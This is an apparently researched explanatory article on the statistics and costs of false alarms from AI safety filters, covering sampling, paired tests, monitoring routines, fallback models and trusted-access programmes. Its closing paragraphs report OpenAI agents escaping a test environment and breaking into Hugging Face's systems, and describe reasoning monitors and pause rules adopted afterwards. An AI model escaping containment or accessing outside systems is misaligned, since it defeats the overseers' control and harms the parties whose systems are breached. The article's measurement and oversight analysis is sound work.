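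Grading adds uncertainty to estimates from live traffic. In the earlier example of 500 flags in 1,000,000 requests, if graders reviewed a random 200 of the flags and called 75% benign, the estimate would be about 375 ± 45 false alarms, or an FPR of 0.033% to 0.042%. That margin combines the chance variation in the number of flags with the sampling error in the 75%. Grading all 500 flags would narrow it only from 12% to 10% of the estimate. Including another day of traffic would narrow it more.

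Comparing two filters takes more data than measuring one. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many items a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size. By the same standard approximation, distinguishing an FPR of 0.05% from one of 0.10% takes about 47,000 legitimate items for each filter, if the filters score separate samples. Distinguishing a detection rate of 90% from one of 95% takes about 430 attacks for each filter, far more than Auto mode's 52 real attacks.

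### Requests from the same user

All of these calculations treat items as independent, but false alarms tend to cluster. If an automated job sends nearly the same text thousands of times and a filter wrongly flags one of those requests, it will probably flag many of the others too, and those extra flags add little information.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate:

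design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

Here m is the number of items in each cluster, such as the number of requests from one user. The intraclass correlation measures how similar items in the same cluster are. It is 0 if two requests from the same user are no more likely to get the same result from the filter than two requests from different users, and 1 if all of a user's requests always get the same result.

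Suppose Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls came from 500 sessions of 20 calls each, and the intraclass correlation was 0.1. The design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 10,000 calls would carry about as much information as 3,450 independent ones. The interval for the FPR would widen from 0.29%–0.54% to about 0.24%–0.67%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions or employees the calls came from, so the 0.29%–0.54% interval is probably too narrow.

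A few very large clusters reduce the effective sample size much more. Suppose one automated job sends 2,000 of 10,000 requests and 8,000 people send one each. With clusters this uneven, m should be the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen request belongs to, which is about 400, rather than the simple average across clusters, which is 1.25. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 41, so the 10,000 requests provide less information than 250 independent requests would. The operator could cap the number of requests counted from any one source, or report the job separately.

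Test sets contain clusters too. Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error with clustering was three times the one without. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, which implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. These figures are for correct answers, not false alarms, but a benign test set made of translations or paraphrases is clustered in the same way. So is AmPermBench, which has 253 actions from 128 prompts.

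Repeating a test averages out random variation in the filter's answers, but it doesn't add new situations. If a tester runs 50 actions ten times each and sees no false alarms, the tester can't use the rule of three to claim an upper limit of 3/500 on the false-positive rate, because the test covers only 50 situations.

Resampling by user, a form of the bootstrap, avoids having to estimate the intraclass correlation. For data from 500 users, the steps are:

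1. Draw 500 users at random from the list, allowing the same user to be drawn more than once.
2. Take all the requests of each drawn user, counting them twice if the user was drawn twice, and calculate the FPR.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same idea for test questions, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. Resampling is unreliable if only two or three users account for all the false alarms, and useless if there are none, because every resample then gives an FPR of zero. In either case, the operator can count users instead. If none of 500 independently chosen users had a false alarm, the rule of three puts the share of users affected over the same period below 0.6%.

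### Comparing two filters on the same traffic

Two filters that score the same requests will agree on most of them, and those requests don't help determine which filter has the higher FPR. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If, out of n legitimate requests, b are flagged only by filter A and c only by filter B, the difference between their false-positive rates is (b − c)/n. If the two rates were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The test calculates how often b + c tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as b to c.

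Suppose filter A flags 50 of 100,000 legitimate requests and filter B flags 36, including 32 that A also flags. An analysis that treats the two counts as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.13, so filters with equal FPRs would differ by at least this much 13% of the time. A paired analysis uses only the requests on which the filters disagree, which are the 18 that only A flags and the four that only B flags. If the FPRs were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the same data give good evidence that B has the lower FPR.

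Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra questions. Graders also have less work, because they can estimate the difference in false alarms by judging only the flags on which the filters disagree, here 22 instead of 54.

The test of Fokou's two configurations of Parallax establishes that the strict one causes more false alarms than the default, but not that it catches more attacks. The strict configuration blocked 18 legitimate actions that the default allowed, and the default blocked none that the strict one allowed. If both were equally likely to block legitimate actions, all 18 disagreements would fall on the same side less than once in 100,000 tests. On the 280 attacks, the strict configuration caught three that the default missed, and the default caught none that the strict one missed. If both were equally good at catching attacks, all three disagreements would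 fall on the same side a quarter of the time.

### The increase of 0.38 points

McNemar's test also helps explain how Anthropic could call about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations statistically insignificant when it announced its first-generation jailbreak filters.

The explanation depends on how Anthropic compared the two systems. If it ran the filters on answers that the unguarded model had already written, the filters could only add refusals, so the disagreements would be 19 to 0. Nineteen flips of a fair coin all land the same way about four times in a million. A test would hardly be necessary, though, since a single added refusal would show that the filters sometimes block an answer that the model would have given. It would be more useful to estimate how often they do so, and the Wilson interval for 19 in 5,000 is 0.24% to 0.59%.

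*Constitutional Classifiers* describes this procedure for a separate set of 1,000 chemistry conversations. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the filters, run on the same inputs and outputs, blocked another 3.4%. The paper doesn't specify whether Anthropic handled the 5,000 ordinary conversations in the same way. Its error bars use the standard error of a binomial proportion, which is the formula for a single refusal rate. Neither document mentions a paired test.

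The claim is easy to reproduce if Anthropic treated the two refusal rates as separate samples. Suppose the model alone refused 50 conversations (1%) and the guarded system refused 69. The estimated increase would be 0.38 percentage points, with an interval of about −0.04 to 0.80, which includes zero. The same analysis would give a non-significant result for any baseline refusal rate above about 0.76%.

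A paired test could also fall short of significance if Anthropic generated new answers for the guarded system, because the model might then refuse some conversations in one run but not the other for reasons unrelated to the filters. If 57 conversations ended in refusal only in the guarded run and 38 only in the unguarded run, the net increase would still be 19, but the result would be just short of significant.

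In any of these cases, a result that is not statistically significant is weak evidence that the filters had no effect. The unpaired interval in the example extends to an increase of 0.8 percentage points, or one extra refusal in every 125 conversations.

### Watching a live dashboard

An ordinary 95% interval is valid when the operator chooses the sample size in advance and checks the result once. But operators of live systems tend to check every day and act as soon as the estimate appears to cross a limit. If a filter's FPR is exactly at the permitted limit and the operator tests for a departure from it at the 5% level, a single check gives a false signal 5% of the time. With five equally spaced checks of the accumulating data, the chance of at least one false signal is 14%, and with 20 it is about 25%. If the operator never stops checking, a false signal is certain to occur eventually.

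Looking at many charts causes a similar problem. A dashboard that tests 20 unrelated categories at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false signal even if nothing has changed. *evalci* corrects for multiple comparisons with standard procedures, such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

A confidence sequence solves the problem of repeated looks. It is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate. The operator can look at any time and stop for any reason without losing this guarantee, but each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

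One way to build a confidence sequence is to compare how well different rates explain the data. Let x be the number of false alarms in the first t thousand legitimate requests, and let λ be a candidate rate per thousand. The operator excludes λ if

x! × e^(λt) / ((1 + t)^(x+1) × λ^x) ≥ 20.

This ratio is the probability of the data averaged over a range of possible rates, with more weight on low rates, divided by the probability of the data if the rate is λ. The formula uses the Poisson approximation, which is accurate when flags are rare. If λ is the true rate, the ratio averages 1 at all times. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks.

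In a staged release, an operator might require an FPR below 0.1% before extending the filter to more users. The operator would expand the release if the whole interval estimate of the FPR is below 0.1%, withdraw the filter if the whole interval is above 0.1%, and otherwise keep collecting data.

| Legitimate requests so far | False alarms | Ordinary exact interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
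| 5,000 | 3 | 0.012% to 0.18% | 0.007% to 0.21% |
| 15,000 | 7 | 0.019% to 0.096% | 0.012% to 0.12% |
| 31,000 | 15 | 0.027% to 0.080% | 0.020% to 0.097% |

An operator who relied on the ordinary interval would expand after 15,000 requests, but the confidence sequence requires about twice as many. The operator would detect a bad filter much sooner. Eight false alarms in the first 1,600 requests would put the whole interval above 0.1% and trigger a withdrawal. With no false alarms, the operator could expand after about 4,750 requests using the confidence sequence, compared with 3,000 using the rule of three.

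The guarantee still depends on independent items and correct verdicts. If one automated job supplies most of the flags, the operator can restrict the count to each user's first request, though this measures a somewhat different rate. If grading takes several days, the sequence should include only fully graded periods. The formula also assumes a constant FPR, so the operator should start a new sequence after changing the filter or its threshold.

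## Who receives the false alarms and how the rate changes over time

A filter's overall false-positive rate (FPR) can be very low even when it keeps blocking one group of users. Suppose 1% of a service's users work in a sensitive field such as toxicology, and everyone sends the same number of legitimate requests. The filter flags 4% of the specialists' requests and 0.01% of everyone else's.

| Group | Legitimate requests a day | FPR | False alarms | Share of false alarms |
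|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 20% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 499 | 100% |

The false-positive rate for individual users can differ widely from the overall rate of 0.05%. A specialist who sends 100 requests a month will have about four false alarms a month, while another user who sends as many will have one about every eight years.

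A random sample of traffic provides little information about a group this small. In 10,000 legitimate requests, about 100 would come from specialists, and about four of those would be false alarms. Estimating the specialists' FPR to within 20% takes about 2,400 of their requests. A random sample would need 240,000 requests to include that many, so sampling the group directly takes much less work.

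Operators rarely know what their users do for a living, so they usually have to divide traffic by topic, customer organisation, product or language. Dividing by topic groups requests rather than people, so a nurse's question about overdoses would fall in the medical segment, but the same nurse's question about a spreadsheet formula would not.

### Chemistry and other scientific requests

The best published comparison is in *Constitutional Classifiers*, where the chemical-weapons filters blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry conversations, about nine times the extra 0.38% they blocked in ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Some of the gap may come from the choice of conversations, because the chemistry ones came from WildChat and Anthropic kept only those that a language model classified as chemistry with at least 99% confidence.

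Harder chemistry questions caused many more false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports an FPR of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of school and university exam questions, and 26.05% on those in GPQA, which experts wrote to be difficult even for graduate students. Anthropic attributes the higher rate to the filter's limited understanding of technical material, and found that larger filters generally had lower FPRs on both sets. But it compared filter sizes at a fixed robustness of 20%, whereas the finished system blocked 95% of test jailbreaks, so the trend may be weaker at a practical threshold.

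Even with these rates, chemists may not have received most of the extra refusals. If 2% of Claude.ai conversations were about chemistry and the 3.4% rate applied to them, those conversations would account for 0.07 of the 0.38 percentage points, or less than a fifth. They would account for half only if chemistry made up about 5.6% of conversations.

Two filters with the same average false-positive rate can raise false alarms on different kinds of requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set a linear probe and two separate classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. The paper doesn't say how many more. In the final system, a flag from the probe only sends the exchange to another classifier, which can clear it. But the probe's score makes up 55% of the combined score, so some of its bias against scientific requests may remain.

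### Biologists and security professionals

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* (Bansal), a secondhand account, puts the overall fallback rate at launch below 5%. If that is right, a filter can have a low overall rate and still block nearly everything one group of users, such as biologists, asks about their field.

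Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained filter cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefit most. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An improvement of this kind can concentrate the remaining fallbacks in one group of users. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks were on everyday questions and 100 were on professional research. If the total falls to 150 and researchers still receive 100, their share rises from 10% to 67%.

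Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August description includes correct flags, and the September one leaves out the researchers.

A company's false-positive rate may not include blocks on professional research. Anthropic notes that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. Such work is legitimate, but the policy requires the filter to block requests of this kind, so a grader who follows the policy will mark the blocks as correct.

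The same problem arises in cybersecurity. Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber filter to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
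| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, managing patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks out of caution a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A filter that processes only text can't check who is doing a penetration test or what authorisation they have, and Anthropic says these are what separate legitimate testing from an attack.

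Suppose an authorised tester sends 1,000 requests, of which 300 involve exploits and 700 are benign. The filter blocks all 300 exploit requests and 14 benign ones. Its FPR is 2% (14 of 700) if only blocks that the policy doesn't call for count as false positives, but 31.4% (314 of 1,000) if every block on the tester's legitimate work counts. An operator that publishes only the first rate should also say which legitimate work the policy forbids.

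Anthropic reports that its cyber filters intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1, and elsewhere in the same announcement describes this as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop comes from a new policy that allows users to look for software vulnerabilities. For example, if half of the old interventions had been on such requests, the new policy alone would remove 50 of every 100, and the filter would need to avoid only ten more to reach 60%.

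Accounts from the people affected are mostly anecdotal. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked in Claude Code, applying to Anthropic's access programme and receiving approval for dual-use security work a few days later. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims, but neither source gives a false-positive rate.

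### Languages and dialects

There is much less evidence about how false-positive rates differ between languages. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists the scarcity of multilingual safety benchmarks among the field's significant gaps. Without such benchmarks, a developer can't easily tell whether a filter is equally accurate in English and Yoruba.

Some groups of users may receive more false alarms than others. Anthropic's 2025 input filter is instructed to flag any conversation that tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content, and any text too obscure to understand. A linguist explaining the grammar of a little-known language could trigger the first instruction, and text in a heavy dialect with unusual spelling might trigger the second. Someone would have to test whether this happens often enough to matter.

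A developer can start by having people translate the same harmless prompts into several languages and comparing the filter's results for each prompt across languages. Translations won't contain the slang, spelling or mixed languages of real users, so the test also needs text from native speakers. The graders have to be fluent too, or they may make the same mistakes as the filter.

### Trusted-access programmes

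A trusted-access programme relaxes the filter for verified users. The operator can raise the threshold, allow certain kinds of request, or turn the filter off. In a 2025 report on its stricter safeguards, Anthropic described manually vetting some users and then exempting them from its classifiers altogether. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but only approved users can use it, and its safeguards are adapted to security or life-science work.

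Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three in October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
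| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Every tier prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Anthropic's life-science programme has enrolled its first participants, and OpenAI's is for selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

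These programmes also change the measured rate for everyone else. Suppose half of the specialists in the example at the start of the section join a programme and their FPR falls from 4% to 0.5%.

| Population | Legitimate requests a day | False alarms | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified specialists | 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% |
| Unverified specialists | 5,000 | 200 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 99 | 0.01% |

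The FPR outside the programme falls from 0.050% to 0.030%, even though the general filter has not changed and unverified specialists are as likely to be blocked as before. Students, independent researchers and small laboratories may find it harder to qualify, so they could make up much of the group whose FPR stays at 4%.

The false-positive rate inside the programme is hard to predict from earlier traffic, because approved users may bring back work they had given up on or taken to another product, and this work is likely to be more sensitive than what they sent before. Graders also need to know each user's tier, since a request to develop an exploit may be allowed under Red Team Access but not under Defense Access.

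Comparing the same people's false-positive rates before and after approval will probably exaggerate the programme's benefit, because people tend to apply after an unusually bad run of blocks and their rate would often have fallen somewhat anyway. The operator can avoid this by running the general filter in shadow mode on verified users' traffic and counting the legitimate requests that it would have flagged but the programme's filter allowed.

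### Why the rate changes

The overall FPR can change when the mix of uses changes, even if the FPR for each kind of use stays the same. If the specialists in the first example grew from 1% to 2% of legitimate traffic, the overall FPR would rise from 0.05% to 0.09%.

New products often cause such shifts. François and colleagues say that safety tools are hard to keep up to date because new uses constantly appear, and mention the spread of speech-to-text systems that transcribe medical consultations. A service that starts to process these transcripts will suddenly receive many more conversations about drugs, injuries and suicide.

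Replacing the model that a filter guards can also change the false-positive rate. An output filter may flag more answers if the new model writes longer or more technical ones. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new model, because the probe takes that model's activations as input.

Revising the policy changes both what the filter should flag and what graders count as a mistake. When Anthropic allowed vulnerability finding, blocking such a request, previously correct, immediately became a false alarm. To separate the effect of a new policy from that of a new filter, an operator can label the same set of requests under both policies and run both filters on it.

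Retraining can raise or lower a filter's FPR. During development of its 2025 filters, Anthropic found that training on every successful attack from its automated testing made the filters refuse too much. It then dropped the less relevant attacks and added roughly as many harmless questions about the same topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. In preliminary experiments, it also reduced false positives by adding training examples from harmless categories that an earlier version had often blocked. An operator who hurriedly retrains a filter after an attack without adding such harmless examples may well raise its FPR.

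### A monitoring routine

A practical routine combines four kinds of measurement, because each can miss changes that another would detect.

1. **Score a fixed reference set.** The operator keeps a private set of harmless examples from each important segment and scores it daily and before each release. Since the examples never change, a change in their scores means that the filter or the software around it has changed. For an output filter, the set needs stored answers as well as fresh ones from the current model, to separate the effects of the two.
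2. **Count flags daily in each segment.** Useful segments include topic, language, product and access tier. The operator should count affected users as well as flags.
3. **Grade a random sample regularly.** Graders might judge 50 flags a week from each large segment and all the flags from small ones. Their verdicts turn the flag rates into estimated FPRs.
4. **Watch the distribution of scores.** The operator tracks what share of traffic scores above the threshold and above several lower levels.

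Counting flags by segment can reveal changes that are hard to see in the total. Suppose one segment normally has ten flags a day and the whole service has 499. If the segment's flags rise to 40, the total rises to 529, which is only 1.3 standard deviations above normal even if flags are independent. Within the segment, the same rise is more than nine standard deviations. An operator who checks many segments every day needs the corrections for repeated testing described earlier.

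Scores below the threshold provide an earlier warning of rising false alarms because there are more of them. If 500 requests a day exceed the threshold and 10,000 exceed a lower level, chance variation is about 4.5% of the smaller count but only 1% of the larger one. A 5% rise would be hard to notice in a day's flags but clear at the lower level. A rise at the lower level doesn't prove that false alarms will increase, but it is a reason to investigate.

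A single measure of change in the whole distribution can miss what happens near the threshold. Lenders often use the population stability index, which divides scores into bands and adds up, over all bands,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

Suppose scores are divided into four bands, and the shares in them, ordered from lowest scores to highest, change from 90%, 9%, 0.95% and 0.05% to 88%, 10.5%, 1.4% and 0.1%. The share in the top band, which the filter flags, has doubled, yet the population stability index is only about 0.005. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change.

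### More false alarms or more attacks

The flag rate rises when the filter makes more mistakes or when more people attack the service. The quickest way to tell which has happened is to grade a random sample of the new flags. The example here shows flags doubling from 500 to 1,000 per million requests for each of these reasons.

| | Before | More false alarms | More attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
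| Benign share of graded flags | 75% | 87% | 38% |
| Estimated false alarms | 375 | 870 | 380 |
| Estimated attacks flagged | 125 | 130 | 620 |

Fifty verdicts would be enough to tell the last two columns apart. The benign share alone can mislead, because both kinds of flag may increase. If flags tripled from 500 to 1,500 and half were benign, the benign share would fall from 75% to 50% while false alarms doubled from 375 to 750.

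If the flag rate rises after a new filter is released, the operator can run the old filter in shadow mode on the new traffic. Suppose the old filter flagged 0.05% of requests last month and flags 0.06% now, while the new one flags 0.10%. The change in traffic accounts for 0.01 percentage points of the rise and the new filter for 0.04. Graders still have to judge the requests that only the new filter flags, since some may be attacks that the old one missed.

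Account records can help distinguish false alarms from an attack before the graders finish. Flags spread over many long-standing customers suggest false alarms, especially if they began within hours of an update. A burst of reworded requests from newly created accounts suggests an attack. Neither pattern is conclusive, because a university course can create hundreds of new accounts in a day and an attacker can take over old ones.

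Specialist segments are the hardest to interpret. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone seeking a biological weapon could ask many of the same questions, and that an attacker can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. If 1% of the requests in a specialist segment are attacks and the filter detects 90% of them, an FPR of 4% gives a flag rate of about 4.9%, so the flag rate overstates the FPR by more than a fifth. Graders who see only single requests may also label a split attack as a series of false alarms. Graders working on these segments should read a sample of whole account histories, as far as the retention rules allow.

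## What false alarms cost

Two filters with the same false-positive rate (FPR) can do very different amounts of damage. If one adds a warning that the user can ignore and the other ends a job that has been running all night, comparing their FPRs misses most of the difference. The expected cost of false alarms is

daily cost = false alarms per day × average cost per false alarm.

The number of false alarms is the number of legitimate items multiplied by the false-positive rate. The harm from each one depends mainly on what the system does after a flag. Users lose time rewording requests or redoing work, and some leave. Staff answer complaints and review flags, and automated systems may sit idle in the meantime. People who see too many false alarms may also ignore the filter or switch it off, which weakens protection against real attacks. Users bear much of the harm, so the operator's accounts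 show only part of it.

A few severe false alarms can cause most of the total harm. Suppose 490 false alarms a day each delay a user by three minutes and ten others each destroy five hours of work. The ten account for 50 of the 74.5 hours lost, or about two thirds, although they make up only 2% of the false alarms. An operator should therefore estimate the harm separately for each kind of response and add up the results.

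### Responses to a flag

The table shows seven responses for a service with 1,000,000 legitimate requests a day and an FPR of 0.05%, which gives 500 false alarms a day. The times are assumptions that an operator would replace with its own measurements.

| Response | What happens to a legitimate item | Assumed loss per false alarm | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | It continues with a caution attached | 5 seconds | 0.7 hours |
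| Confirmation | It continues once the user approves | 20 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| Automatic retry | An agent looks for another way to do the task | 30 seconds | 4.2 hours |
| Routing to another model | A weaker model answers | 1 minute | 8.3 hours |
| Refusal | The user rewords it or gives up | 3 minutes | 25 hours |
| Human review | It waits until a reviewer decides | 10 minutes of the reviewer's time | 83 hours |
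| Termination | The whole job ends | 1 hour | 500 hours |

On these assumptions, halving the FPR of a filter that refuses requests would save 12.5 hours a day. Replacing the refusals with automatic retries would save about 21 hours a day without changing the FPR.

A milder response usually does less to stop a real attack, since a warning or a request for confirmation leaves the decision to an agent or a person who may get it wrong. Operators can reserve mild responses for the points where a mistaken block would waste the most work. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, an agent can delegate part of a task to a second agent. The filter can block the delegation, but it can only attach a warning to the results the second agent returns. Anthropic chose this over discarding the results, which would waste finished work after a false alarm.

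How much a false alarm disrupts work also depends on whether anyone is present to respond. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a task when the GPT-6 Astra model appears to be doing something unauthorised. ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex may then ask the user to review the action, but a task that a developer runs through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may interrupt long-running agents and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it doesn't estimate how often.

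Some responses affect far more than the flagged item. For GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the customer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may withdraw access for only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. In that case, one mistaken decision at a company with 200 users could interrupt all of them but would count as a single false alarm.

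### Denial and retry in auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent can continue after most false alarms. With each denial, it receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code normally asks the user how to proceed, but it ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface.

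Anthropic says that a false positive "costs a single retry" and that the agent usually finds another route. It doesn't report how often the agent succeeds or how long the agent spends trying.

If false alarms were independent, at an FPR of 0.4% per call, any three consecutive calls would have about a 1 in 16 million chance of all being false alarms. But a retry tends to resemble the action the filter just blocked. If the filter wrongly denies each retry with probability r, a fraction r² of the agent's initial false alarms will lead to a third consecutive denial.

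Suppose each retry takes 30 seconds, a stopped agent waits 15 minutes for its user, and ending an unattended process wastes three hours. The average time lost to an initial false alarm is then as follows.

| Chance that the filter denies a retry | False alarms that lead to a third denial | Average loss with a user available | Average loss when unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
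| 10% | 1% | 0.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 50% | 25% | 4.5 minutes | 46 minutes |

The harm a false alarm does to an unattended job can vary by a factor of about 90, depending on how often the filter denies retries. An operator can measure how often this happens from session logs by counting how many mistaken denials are followed by another denial and how many are followed by an allowed action that completes the same step.

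The limit of 20 denials matters mostly in long sessions. At a false-positive rate of 0.4% per call, an agent would reach 20 false alarms after 5,000 scored calls on average, though repeated blocks on the same kind of action could bring it to the limit much sooner.

A successful retry can still leave the user worse off. If the filter wrongly blocks an upload and the agent saves the report on the local disk instead, the log records a completed task, but a colleague who needed the report doesn't receive it. Retries can't resolve every false alarm. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions the filter should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. If the filter wrongly puts a legitimate transfer in this category, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

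### Routing flagged requests to another model

Developers of the most capable models increasingly send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as requests that looked like distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. The announcement confirms the launch figure that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, which includes correct flags.

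A request's topic now determines which model answers it. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Original model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology with possible harmful uses |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
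| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |

Opus 5 and 5.5 block suspected distillation outright. Users see a notice whenever the model changes, and they can turn off automatic switching. If they do, the conversation pauses after a flag, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Unless API customers configure a fallback, a blocked request returns the usual success code with a separate reason for stopping, so a program that doesn't check the reason could mistake a block for a finished answer.

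One flag can affect many later messages because the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the filter wrongly flags the fifth of 30 messages and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model answers 26 of them. Switching back may not help, since the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again.

A developer can estimate the loss in quality by running the same legitimate tasks on both models. If the stronger model completes 80 of 100 tasks and the weaker one completes 70, each fallback reduces the number of completed tasks by an average of 0.1, and each refusal reduces it by 0.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI made a similar comparison possible for Fable 5 by publishing one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

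The benchmarks also triggered flags far more often than Anthropic's average of fewer than 5% of sessions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, while Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported a refusal rate of about 35%. Like other stress-test results, these rates don't contradict the figure for ordinary traffic.

Users may also be charged when a filter makes a mistake. Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output if they were flagged for biology, distillation or the development of advanced language models. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories, but it doesn't publish the rates. It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories, including cybersecurity. If a filter interrupts an answer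 partway through, the user pays for the input and the text already produced. The fallback answer is charged separately.

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company's filters sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2 and that it expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but gives no percentage. Many of the checks applied to whole accounts, and affected users could regain the newer model by joining a trusted-access programme. OpenAI planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on single requests, which would make each false alarm less harmful.

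A company can lose its users' trust even when a restriction affects a very small share of traffic. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026) reports that Fable 5 originally had a hidden restriction, which Anthropic estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and Anthropic made the restriction visible. WinBuzzer notes that the affected sessions were concentrated among people testing the model's most advanced abilities.

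Text that the user didn't write can trigger a fallback, since Anthropic's filters also check files, search results and other material that the model reads. In general, attackers can deny legitimate users a service by triggering a filter's false alarms.

### Review work and paused systems

Human review quickly becomes expensive. If each alarm takes ten minutes, a reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so 500 false alarms a day would need more than ten full-time reviewers. If there are too few reviewers, they have to leave some alarms unread or spend less time on each one.

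Analysts in security operations centres, who monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, have long had this problem. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed such analysts about their alarms. Many of the alarms that analysts dismissed were "benign triggers", in which a rule had correctly detected an activity that was legitimate in that organisation. A more accurate detector would still raise these alarms unless an operator gave it more information about what is normal there, as a developer does by adding the company's storage to auto mode's settings. The study was qualitative, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

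Alarm fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alarms after seeing many false ones. Because of it, the harm from one false alarm depends on how many others there are. A reviewer who gets five alarms a day may investigate them all, while one who gets 200 may begin to dismiss those that look familiar, including real ones. Multiplying the number of alarms by ten minutes of review each counts the reviewer's time but leaves out the attacks missed because of alarm fatigue.

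OpenAI adopted a rule that makes serious alarms harder to dismiss after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its technical report on the incident describes monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions during training and testing. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

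Press accounts describe a stricter rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for an immediate pause when the 30 minutes end, and SecurityWeek describes the pause as required. SecurityWeek also reports that the monitoring standards apply when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or in tests.

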